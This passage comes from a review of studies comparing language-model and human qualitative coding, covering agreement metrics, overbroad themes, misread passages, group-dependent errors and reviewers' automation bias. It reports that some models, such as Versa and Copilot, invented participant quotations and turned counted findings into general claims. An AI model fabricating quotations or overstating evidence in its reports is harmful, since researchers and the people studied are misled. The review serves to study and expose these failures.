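The program's pairing method also keeps scores high for vague lists. It first finds the best one-to-one pairing between the two lists. If one list is longer, it matches each leftover theme to the most similar theme in the shorter list, then averages all the scores. Suppose people found seven themes and a model found three. If the three one-to-one pairs score 0.92 each and the four leftovers score 0.80 each, the average is about 0.85, even though the model missed four of the seven themes and its recall would be 43%.

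A broad theme scores well under this arrangement because it overlaps with several narrower ones. For example, "Patients' experiences of exercising at home" would be fairly close to themes about cost, space, safety and motivation. A precise theme about the cost of equipment would match one of these closely and the rest less well. The broad theme may therefore get a decent average score even though it is much less informative.

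The results for lung disease are consistent with this. Human coders found seven themes. When Gemini coded the transcripts one at a time, it produced 185 codes and grouped them into 11 themes, with an average similarity of 0.840. When it received all the transcripts in one file, it produced only ten codes and three themes, but the score rose to 0.866. Shorter lists did not always score higher. The shorter list scored lower in the POTS study, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with lists of 11 to 27 themes. Still, the lung disease results suggest that the score can stay high when most of the detail is lost.

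### Which codes models find difficult

Hill and colleagues conclude that models do best at deductive coding. But Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, reviewed 42 studies published up to December 2025 and found the strongest performance in inductive work, where agreement often exceeded 80% for descriptive themes. Differences in how the studies measure performance explain most of the contradiction. Inductive studies tend to report how many themes overlap, while deductive studies tend to score individual decisions, which is a harder test.

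Deductive results also vary greatly with the task. In the review's deductive content analyses, kappa ranged from about 0.7 to 0.96. In one study, ChatGPT searched 10,000 Reddit posts for side effects of treatment and agreed with people more than 99% of the time on serious ones. If serious side effects are rare in the posts, that percentage has the same weakness as the 93.5% from the focus group.

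Studies more consistently find that models do better on descriptive codes than on interpretive ones. Llama 3 correctly coded every test passage about travelling to the site by car and 96% of those about substance use, but only 64% of those about earlier communication about suicide. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues also report that agreement fell to about 30% for culturally nuanced themes. That figure comes from a single study by Sakaguchi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to analyse Japanese interviews, so it is weak evidence about other languages or newer models.

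It is less clear that models are worse than people at interpretation, because interpretive codes seem to lower people's agreement too. In the focus group, the models' average kappa was 0.02 for the code about involving patients in design, but one of the two analysts scored 0.01. For the code about human and AI interactions in healthcare, the models averaged 0.50 and the analysts 0.11. These comparisons are very uncertain because the panel applied each code to only about eight segments, if the estimate of 78 labels is right. For example, Claude's kappa for the code about consent was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.89.

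### Whether the mistakes change a study's conclusions

Researchers may care more about whether coding errors change the findings than about individual labels. Hudde and Taflinger could test this because their respondents had also rated fictional dating profiles in an experiment. Only some of the profiles named a political party. Respondents who had written that they were unwilling to date across party lines should lose more interest when a profile named the other party.

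The estimated loss of interest was almost identical whether the researchers, the students or the models did the coding. This held even for mid-range models, whose kappas were clearly lower than those of the best. Because the outcome came from the respondents' own behaviour and did not depend on anyone's coding, this is a better check than another comparison with a human label.

The test was forgiving, however. It combined the 15 codes into four broad categories: unwilling, willing, dependent on the situation, and other. If a model confused "unwilling: conflict" with "unwilling: different", the mistake didn't count, because both codes were in the unwilling category. The analysis also averaged across 1,060 people, so scattered errors had little effect on the estimates.

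Model errors could more easily change the conclusions of a study that used the detailed codes. The researchers applied "unwilling: conflict" to 4.4% of the answers, or about 62 people. A model that found all 62 but wrongly added the code to 2% of the other answers would apply it to 89 people, an increase of more than 40%, while its overall accuracy would still look excellent. The finding that conclusions hardly change therefore applies to broad categories and averages. Researchers who want to report how many people gave a particular reason would need to test that count separately.

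### How old the models are

| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and colleagues | GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| Balt and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | April 2024 |
| Hill and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 (also used through QualiGPT's prompts) | May to August 2025 |
| Hudde and Taflinger | Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Bai and Finkelstein | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | November 2025 to February 2026 |

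None of these comparisons includes a model released since mid-2026, and the oldest results are the least reliable guide to current systems. Llama 3 could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so Balt and colleagues had to split their interviews into windows. Llama 3 sometimes identified an earlier meeting as the last contact with the person who died because the later meeting was outside the window. A model that can read the whole interview at least has the information to avoid that mistake.

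Newer models will probably match human coding more closely, since each provider's more advanced models did so on the survey answers. But the two students agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.60, and Claude 4.5 Opus already agrees with the researchers more often than either student does. Further gains on that benchmark could come from reading the answers better or from imitating the two researchers' habits more closely, and kappa alone would not show which.

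## Overgeneralised themes, misread passages and invented quotations

Two models with the same kappa can make very different mistakes, and reviewers notice some kinds much more easily than others. A reviewer can catch an invented quotation in seconds with a text search, but may have to read the transcripts in full to find a theme the model left out.

### Broad labels

*Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model analyses of interviews with 17 Ugandan women. The women were recovering from surgery for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury in which urine leaks through an opening between the bladder and the vagina. Six researchers from Uganda and the United States developed the codebook for the human analysis. One of them later gave the translated transcripts to Versa, a private version of GPT-4o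 run by the University of California, San Francisco. Versa analysed the interviews once without a codebook and once with the researchers' codebook.

Without the codebook, Versa described the women's experience of fistula under two themes, "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact". Anyone who knew the research question could have written both before the first interview. The codebook made little difference. With it, Versa produced "physical symptoms and impact", "emotional distress" and "coping mechanisms". The researchers' themes included "urinary incontinence while sleeping", "wearing a diaper or padding", "negative emotions" and "self-hatred". "Self-hatred" is a finding about these women, although "negative emotions" would suit almost any study of illness.

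The researcher who made the comparison had also coded transcripts for the human analysis and knew which output was which. Two colleagues, who also knew, reviewed the judgements and agreed with all of them. The team had planned to compare how specific the themes were, but added the comparison of labels after the analysis. Readers can still judge the labels for themselves.

A topic summary such as "physical symptoms" is hard to fault. To replace it with a more informative theme, a reviewer has to reread the passages and work out what the women said about those symptoms.

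A model can also overgeneralise individual words. The women talked about "digging" and carrying a "jerrycan" when they described their daily work. Versa kept the idea of physical activity but used neither word.

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* includes a case where the lost word mattered more. Its 31 participants were disabled university students who had tried a robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. One student worried that robots might have unintended agendas, "like sexism, racism, and ableism". A human analyst coded this as "concern over ableism and other biases", while Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded it as "concern about AI bias and discrimination". The human code also drops sexism and racism, but it keeps ableism, the prejudice most relevant to the study.

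The two codes had a cosine similarity of 0.639, the highest of any pair in the study, so a program that sent the least similar pairs to a reviewer first would have sent this one last. A reviewer would have to compare the code with the student's sentence to see which words the code had left out.

This evidence comes from only six pairs of codes, the three most similar and the three least similar. One researcher rated them, knowing which codes were the model's, and some of her ratings are debatable. For example, another student found the robot's hand movements overwhelming, and the researcher objected that Claude's phrase "anxious users" turned a personal disclosure into a claim about a population. But the student had said "for someone who has anxiety", which is already a general phrase.

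### Merged and missing themes

The human analyst of the robot interviews had a theme called "power dynamics", about being in control and feeling empowered. None of Claude's five themes was about control, and Claude had spread the remarks from "power dynamics" fairly evenly over three of them.

The study measured how far the two analyses grouped the same remarks together, whatever they called the groups. It used adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance as kappa does. A score of 0 means the groupings match no better than chance, and 1 means they are identical. The themes scored 0.23, clearly better than chance but far from identical. The study had no second human analysis to compare with, and another person might not have created a theme about power either.

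If the theme was worth having, a reviewer of Claude's output would have trouble recovering it, because each remark about control was in a theme where it looked reasonable. The reviewer would have to read the remarks in three themes together and notice that some shared a concern the theme titles did not mention.

The fistula study gives a rough count of the codes a model can miss. The researchers had 54 codes and Versa had 39, of which 35 expressed the same concepts as human codes. That leaves 19 human codes, about a third, without a counterpart. But some of these may not be oversights, because the team took part of its codebook from the interview guide and from theories of behaviour, while Versa created its codes from the transcripts without either.

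Versa's four additional codes are not clear mistakes. One, "multiple surgeries", covered first, second, repeated and failed operations. The researchers had decided not to distinguish between these because the women did not always make clear which operation they meant.

Searching for missing codes by hand would take much longer than producing the list. Versa's codes and written analysis took about 2.5 hours of a person's time, compared with 15 hours for the human codebook and analysis. The researchers spent another 59 hours applying their codes to the transcripts, which Versa did not attempt. A reviewer looking only for omissions could work faster, but would still have to read all 17 interviews.

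Researchers at the University of Missouri tested BERTopic, an older kind of topic-modelling program that groups similar passages, on 32 interviews with nursing teachers, practitioners and students about generative AI. They did not test a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. According to Emarat Al Youm's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستمع لكلامنا لكنه لا يفهم ماذا نقصد* (2026), a newspaper article on the study, BERTopic produced at least one sufficiently similar topic for 11 of the 12 themes that people had identified. It sometimes merged several ideas into one general topic and sometimes split one theme into several small ones.

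As with the similarity scores described earlier, one broad topic can count as a match for several narrower themes, so the model can score 11 out of 12 even if it has merged many of them. Splitting a theme doesn't lower the score either, because one similar fragment is enough for a match.

The Missouri team turned its checks into a six-stage procedure, the Alignment and Usefulness Rating Audit (AURA), for judging whether machine-generated themes fit the data and are useful. Chau Tong, one of the researchers, says in KBIA's *New Mizzou research seeks to streamline focus group data using artificial intelligence* (2026) that "you have to have the human truth" to judge the output. The team could identify the unmatched theme only because people had already analysed the interviews.

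### What happens to "some" and "many"

A theme can also be worded as if it covers more participants than it does. Versa's second fistula analysis includes the sentence "Women described feelings of shame, despair, isolation, and loneliness", without giving the number of women, out of 17, who described them. It also includes the claim that marriages often deteriorated, leading to separation or abandonment. At the start of the study, nine of the women were married or living with a partner, and three were separated. Those figures don't refute the claim, since a marriage can deteriorate without ending, but a reviewer would need to count how many women described this before accepting "often".

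The best measurements of this error come from summaries of scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- A statement about a stated number or share becomes a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective".
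- A result in the past tense, about the people studied, moves into the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation, so that "patients benefited from the therapy" turns into advice to use it.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such generalisation. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them with a simple prompt, 65 of its summaries contained one, an increase of 45 percentage points. The increase was 69 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for DeepSeek and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there was none for Claude 2. Where a summary was broader than its source, the most common change was from a quantified statement to a general one.

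Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of articles with expert summaries from a medical journal's digest. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. The difference in frequency is smaller than this ratio suggests. If 40% of the expert summaries contained a generalised conclusion, for example, about 76% of the model summaries would, which is roughly twice the expert rate.

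Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies often made it overgeneralise more. With that instruction, the increase in generalised conclusions rose from 45 to 60 points for ChatGPT-4o and from 26 to 67 for DeepSeek. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* therefore lists avoiding such prompts as a possible remedy. That advice doesn't suit every model, because the same instruction reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's increase from 11 points to 4. Using the least random setting cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a more typical setting.

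Summaries and themes both compress a longer text and can lose the words that limit a claim, but the percentages for summaries do not apply to themes. A summary has one source text with a stated conclusion, so a reader can compare the two. An analyst builds a theme from many passages and is supposed to say something that no participant said in full. Analysts also routinely name themes in the present tense and without numbers. By Peters and Chin-Yee's standard, "patients feel abandoned after discharge" would count as a generalisation even if every patient had said so.

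The loss of quantities seems likely to carry over from summaries of studies to qualitative coding, because models turn counts into general statements in both. It is also easy to overlook. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters said that a generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until a reader finds that it has changed the meaning. A reviewer can check for it by counting the participants who support each general statement in a theme's description, and any who said the opposite.

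### Misread passages

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) examined misreading in much larger samples. They had GPT-4o apply six codes to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed whether new projects had succeeded. For each code, one researcher then judged whether it fit each of 60 randomly chosen emails to which the model had applied it.

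The published shares correspond to 100 wrong labels out of 360. The researcher sorted these errors into two classes. In misinterpretation, the model did not follow the code's definition. In meta-discussion, the email argued about a criterion without using it to judge the project. Twelve emails had both kinds of error.

| Code | Wrong labels out of 60 | Misinterpretation | Meta-discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
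| Mentor engagement | 32 | 31 | 4 |
| Technical and market | 28 | 27 | 2 |
| Cultural alignment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Policy compliance | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Community vitality | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Corporate involvement | 5 | 1 | 4 |

GPT-4o applied the "mentor engagement" code to many emails that mentioned a mentor without describing the quality of the mentoring, although the definition in its prompt excluded them. It made a similar error with "technical and market", which excluded emails that only described what the software was for. Because both errors break the codebook's rules, a reviewer can identify most of them by checking the email against the written definition. But reviewers who rely on the code's name will miss them, because an email signed by a mentor looks like one about mentors.

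Miscoding meta-discussion is closer to misreading in the ordinary sense. An email saying that a project's licence is valid judges the project by its policy compliance. An email arguing that no written rule requires a particular kind of licence uses the same vocabulary but makes no claim about whether the project complies. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to work out what the writer was trying to do, and may need to read the previous message.

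An earlier test had shown little sign of these problems. On 120 emails that two experts had coded, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.83 for mentor engagement. But the experts had applied the code to only about eight of those emails. The model applied it to about nine, seven of them correctly, so its precision was 78%, compared with 47% in the audit. The researchers also tightened their own rule after the audit showed how common meta-discussion was, but this explains little of the drop in precision, since 31 of the 32 wrong labels involved misinterpretation.

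The team then ran GPT-4o a second time on the four codes with the most errors. The second prompt included the email, the definition and the model's first explanation, along with descriptions of the two kinds of error. The researchers told the model to withdraw the label only if none of the reasons for it held up. For two of the four codes, they also added specific warnings. For mentor engagement, for example, they told the model to be suspicious of writers who mentioned being mentors without linking this to the project's status.

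| Code | Wrong labels | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels withdrawn | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 32 | 27 | 7 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Technical and market | 28 | 21 | 2 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 16 | 12 | 3 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

Across the four codes, the second pass caught 67 of 88 wrong labels (76%) and withdrew 12 of 152 correct ones. The share of wrong labels fell from 37% to 13%. The second pass did worst on policy compliance, the code where meta-discussion was most common, missing five of that code's 12 wrong labels.

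These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers tested the second pass on the same 60 emails per code that they had used to learn about the errors, so the prompt may suit those emails better than new ones. The F1 figures draw partly on the same sample. The person who judged the labels had also read the model's explanations. They were supposed to judge only the email against the definition and to use the explanation just to find the relevant passage and classify the error, but Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's framing may still have influenced the judgements.

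The second pass also examined only emails that the model had labelled, so it could not recover emails the model had missed. Dunivin and colleagues recommend applying labels generously in the first pass, so that fewer passages are missed and the second pass has more to remove. Where a code is common or omissions are frequent, they also suggest sampling the unlabelled passages, and running a second pass on the unlabelled passages if the sample reveals many omissions.

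One misreading in the robot interviews is clear even without a code definition. A student said that the robot listened like a sounding board, and that it would be great if it could help with something, "maybe help me write an essay". Claude coded this as "robot useful for practical tasks like emailing". The code gives the wrong task and presents help the student only wished for as something the robot already provided. A reviewer who had the remark in view could correct both errors. The human code, "sense of being listened to", covers the student's comment about listening, and the researcher criticised Claude mainly for leaving that out.

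### Invented and shortened quotations

In its first fistula analysis, Versa gave four quotations for each of its two themes, but four of the eight were not in the transcripts. One, attributed to Participant 4, was "Emotionally, the respondent faced significant distress and embarrassment due to the fistula." A participant would not call herself "the respondent", so an attentive reader could catch this one without opening the transcript, but an invented quotation in the first person would not contain that clue.

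The way the researchers combined the interviews may explain the error. Versa analysed each transcript in a separate chat, and a researcher then pasted the 17 analyses, without the transcripts, into a new chat and asked for one overall analysis. The sentence about Participant 4 reads like Versa's summary of her interview, and Versa may have presented that summary as her words when it combined the analyses. Pechilis and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they warn that the combining step may have lost or rearranged information.

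Versa did better in the analysis that used the human codebook, where two of 11 quotations were paraphrases and one was attributed to the wrong participant. Jowsey and others' count for Copilot can be roughly compared with De Paoli's for GPT-4o, since both come from the parenting interviews.

| System and method | Quotations checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, all interviews in one prompt | 8 | 7 fabricated |
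| Versa, no codebook, separate analyses combined | 8 | 4 not in the transcripts |
| Versa, human codebook, separate analyses combined | 11 | 2 paraphrased, 1 wrong participant |
| GPT-4o, one interview at a time, steps separated | 21 | None fabricated, 4 shortened |

These samples are small, and the checkers used different rules for altered wording. But Versa runs on GPT-4o, the model De Paoli used, so the model alone does not determine how often quotations are invented. The input it has when selecting quotations probably matters too.

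Reviewers can find invented quotations by searching for them. They should search only the named participant's transcript, because a search of the whole dataset would not catch a real quotation attributed to the wrong participant. They should also check who is speaking, since most of the evidence errors in Hill and colleagues' focus group came from coding the facilitators' words.

A genuine quotation can also mislead because of where it ends. One woman recalled people telling her that she would never heal, that a bladder was like a plastic bag that nobody could sew, and that she was meant to die. Versa ended the quotation there, so it showed other people's cruelty but omitted her suicidal thoughts. In the next sentence of the transcript, she said she had asked herself why she didn't kill herself.

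In another quotation, a woman said that neighbours kept seeing the same soiled cloths on her washing line, and that on days without soap she dried them unwashed. Versa cut the middle of her account and kept "Whoever passes smells them", so the reader cannot tell what smells or how it relates to fistula.

A word-for-word search would match the first of these quotations in full. It would also match the second if the program allowed for the ellipsis. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to read the text around each quotation and what the model cut from the middle. This is a small job for 19 quotations, and the only check in this group that needs a person's judgement. The reviewer could also count how many of the women are quoted. Versa's set of eight quotations came from five of the 17 women, and its set of 11 came from eight.

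### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Pechilis and colleagues suggest that Versa dropped words such as "jerrycan" because GPT-4o was trained mostly on Western text. That is plausible, but they had no American interviews for comparison, and Versa might have dropped unusual words from those too. To test whether errors depend on the speaker, researchers need interviews in which different groups answer the same questions.

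*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 on 19 codes, using interviews machine-translated into English. The study had 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of them by hand. Each prompt to the models included a detailed definition and four worked examples.

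The models applied most codes too often, some more than others. The sociologists distinguished ambitions, such as wanting a child to become a doctor, from aspirations, such as wanting a child to live with dignity. They found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones. The ratio in GPT-3.5's coding was about 3. The model's counts would therefore have made these parents seem much less concerned with religion, relative to other values, than the sociologists' coding suggests.

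Ashwin and colleagues used regression to test whether the errors could be predicted from characteristics of the person interviewed, including refugee status, age, sex, education, income and experience of trauma. Random errors should not be predictable in this way, but for many of the 19 codes they were. The researchers also trained small conventional classifiers on the sociologists' coding. These classifiers' errors were significantly related to the characteristics for only one code, which is about what chance alone would produce in 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold.

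The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from the same sociologists whose coding was the reference standard. If the sociologists had treated refugees and hosts differently, the classifiers could have copied this without showing any bias on the test. The researchers had also helped develop the classifier method. Neither point explains why the language models' errors varied with the speaker, although the sociologists' own habits could account for some of the variation.

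The errors changed some of the findings. In the sociologists' coding, low educational ambitions for a child were significantly more common in interviews with refugees. In GPT-3.5's coding, they were less common in those interviews, though the difference was not significant. In the model's coding, parents were also significantly more likely to have low ambitions for sons, a result the sociologists' coding did not support.

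Two equally accurate models can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose researchers interview 100 refugees and 100 hosts, and 30 refugees and 20 hosts express low ambitions. Models A and B each miscode 25 of the 200 interviews, so both are 87.5% accurate.

| | Refugees with the code | Hosts with the code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct coding | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Model A | 31 (6 missed, 7 added) | 24 (4 missed, 8 added) | +7 |
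| Model B | 20 (11 missed, 1 added) | 31 (1 missed, 12 added) | −11 |

In both groups, Model A misses 20% of the people who should have the code and adds it to 10% of those who should not. The difference between the groups shrinks to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of its true size, from 10 to 7, but keeps its direction. A researcher who knew the two error rates could divide 7 by 0.7 to recover the 10. Model B mostly misses refugees who should have the code and adds it to hosts who should not, so the difference reverses. Interviewing 10,000 people in each group, with the same error rates, would leave the reversed difference just as large and make it look far more certain.

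To find the pattern in model B's errors, a reviewer would have to count missed and added labels separately for each group. Viewed one by one, the errors would look like ordinary slips, such as a missed remark or an extra label. Comparing accuracy between the groups would not reveal the pattern either, since the model makes 12 errors on refugees and 13 on hosts.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer errors on these interviews, though Ashwin and colleagues suspected that the limitations would persist as models improved. Fewer errors would do less damage, but they might not be evenly split between the two groups.

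Checking only the labels that model B applied would not correct its result, even if the reviewer made no mistakes. Removing the surplus labels would lower the count by one refugee and 12 hosts, leaving 19 in each group. The data would then show no difference between refugees and hosts, when the true difference is ten.

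## Automation bias, anchoring and the effect of fluent text

The calculation for model B assumed a reviewer who made no mistakes. Real reviewers usually see the model's label before judging the passage themselves, and the label can change what they decide. They may skip their own check, or read carefully and still lean towards the label. They may also follow the label because it is right. Agreement with the model rises in all three cases, so agreement alone doesn't show why reviewers accepted the label.

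### Accepting wrong labels and overlooking missing ones

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, as when a reviewer keeps "positive view of the app" on the sarcastic remark about another password. An error of omission is a failure to notice a problem that the system did not flag, as when a reviewer finishes a transcript without noticing that the model skipped a worry about money.

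Errors of commission can be very common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures don't include the same readers' accuracy without any suggestion, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave.

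The evidence on omissions is older. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces both errors to studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, where people used automated systems without AI. According to the report, the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency, a related failure to monitor a system closely enough, and found that it occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. An analyst who checks labels while merging codes and drafting a report works under those conditions.

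Automation bias can occur even when suggestions make people more accurate overall. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that most research on decision-support systems finds better performance but often overlooks the new errors these systems introduce. Suppose a model codes 80 of 100 passages correctly, and the coders' results are as follows.

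| | Correct where the model is right (80 passages) | Correct where the model is wrong (20 passages) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders without suggestions | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Coders who review suggestions | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Suggestions raise the number of passages the coders get right from 70 to 80, but among the passages the model gets wrong, that number falls from 14 to eight. A study that reported only the total could call this a success and leave out the six extra mistakes. The review also doesn't improve on the model's own total, because the coders correct eight of its labels and change eight correct ones to wrong ones.

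### Telling automation bias from anchoring, trust and learning

Anchoring is a shift in judgement towards a value seen beforehand, whether or not that value is right. It can happen without a machine or any trust in the source, and even when the coder has read the whole passage. Suppose coders rate how frustrated the patient with the password sounds, from 1 to 5, and those who work without a suggestion average 3.0. If coders who first see a 2 average 2.6, and coders who first see a 4 average 3.4, the suggestions have shifted the average ratings towards the values shown.

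This result alone does not rule out automation bias, because some coders in each group may have copied the number without reading. Researchers could tell another group that the suggestion came from a random draw. If the shift remained, reliance on the machine could not explain it. A log of which coders opened the surrounding transcript would also help separate the two effects, since coders showing automation bias accept the suggestion instead of checking it, while anchoring can persist even when they check. Both can affect the same coder, so an experiment may only show how much each contributes.

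Justified trust looks like automation bias as long as the model is right. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 short texts for what they implied about the speaker, and saw the model's output only after making their own judgements. The model sometimes found a label they had missed, such as "vegetarian" for the Italian sentence "This doesn't look vegetarian!" An annotator who then adds the label agrees more with the model and improves the coding. An annotator with justified trust, unlike one with automation bias, would still reject a wrong suggestion.

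Coders can also learn from suggestions. A coder who sees several emails correctly labelled "mentor engagement" may work out that a mentor's signature is not enough for the code, and should then code new emails better after the suggestions stop. If the model applies the code too widely, the coder may learn the wrong rule and keep using it.

| Explanation | What a coding study would observe | Comparison that would test it |
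|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Coders keep wrong labels, miss uncoded passages and consult the transcript less | The same passages with and without suggestions, scored separately where the model is wrong or silent, with a log of what coders opened |
| Anchoring | Judgements shift towards the value coders saw, even after careful reading | Different suggestions for the same passage, including some that coders know to be random |
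| Justified trust | Coders adopt right suggestions and reject wrong ones | Right and wrong suggestions, scored against a reference standard from blind coding |
| Learning | Coders do better on new passages after the suggestions stop | Later passages without suggestions, for coders who had them earlier and coders who did not |

The reference standard has to come from blind coding, because coders who see the model's labels shift their own towards them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports this shift among 410 annotators.

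An experiment can be hard to interpret without a group that works unaided. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emission figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggested figures themselves and presented them as the work of an AI. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the task's rules to spot.

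The 31% looks like automation bias, but participants may not have understood the rules. Their responses to one correct suggestion support the second explanation. They needed to understand a technical distinction to recognise that the suggested figure was right, and only 21% handled it correctly. Participants who accepted whatever the AI offered would have accepted that figure too.

The data contain another sign of over-reliance. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more favourable views let more errors through, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is a correlation, so something else about these participants could explain it. The breakdown by type of error is probably more useful for coding, because confused digits resemble a misquotation and rule errors resemble a label that breaks the codebook.

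### How fluent text could hide errors

Reviewers often notice a human coder's mistake through signs of haste, such as a half-finished label or a note that contradicts the label. A language model writes its wrong labels as neatly as its right ones, so reviewers lose that cue. "Robot useful for practical tasks like emailing" reads like a good code until someone compares it with the student's remark about help with an essay. A written justification can make the error even harder to notice if the reviewer checks whether the argument makes sense instead of whether the passage supports it.

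*Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent, assured language plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments on answers and explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' answers to exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

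The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimated chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers could not get much of it from the text.

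The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all three models, people scored 0.54 on this with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

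People also gave lower estimates of the chance that the model's answer was right when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers selected responses whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a model sounds equally sure of everything, readers lose a signal they can use. However, better-matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate.

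Most participants knew little about the exam topics. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right on 39% of those questions. A reviewer who can see the passage has much better evidence than these participants had, but one who sees only a theme's title and description is in a position closer to theirs.

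*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a comparable gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Retrieved passages, like a model's explanations, can make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanation or both. Their confidence in wrong judgements averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was higher with retrieved passages than with explanations alone. Reviewers who see the transcript beside the code can check the code against it, but they may still be overconfident.

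None of these experiments varied fluency alone. Longer explanations also contain more claims, and even the short ones were fluent. A direct test would show reviewers the same wrong code in fluent and clumsy wording and compare how many notice the mistake in each version.

### A blind preference for the model's codes

*Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to separate good wording from good coding. The researchers took 24 segments from 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being and paired codes that researchers had written earlier with codes from a language model. Four evaluators with experience of qualitative research saw both sets side by side, along with the interview transcripts, and chose the codes that better captured the meaning and addressed the research question. They did not know which codes were the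 model's.

The evaluators chose the model's codes in 58 of 95 cases, or 61%. (One evaluator declined to choose for the last segment.) The total depends heavily on one person.

| Evaluator | Chose the model's codes | Chose the human codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 13 | 11 |

Without Evaluator 1, the count is 38 to 34. The model's codes won a majority in 12 segments and the human codes in six, with six ties. This is still a respectable result for the model, but weak evidence of a general preference. All four evaluators were co-authors of the paper, though they did not design the study or write the prompts.

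The model's codes may have been better. In written comments, the evaluators praised them for capturing metaphors, tensions and contradictions, and criticised some of the human codes as broad or redundant. However, the researchers had helped the model by revising its prompt seven times and including their description of excellent codes in it.

The other reading is that the model's codes were better phrased. Martinez Montes and colleagues suggest this because the evaluators repeatedly described them as concise and well formulated, even though some lacked a deeper connection to what the participant meant. The human codes were often longer and less uniform, which can make them look less precise in a side-by-side comparison.

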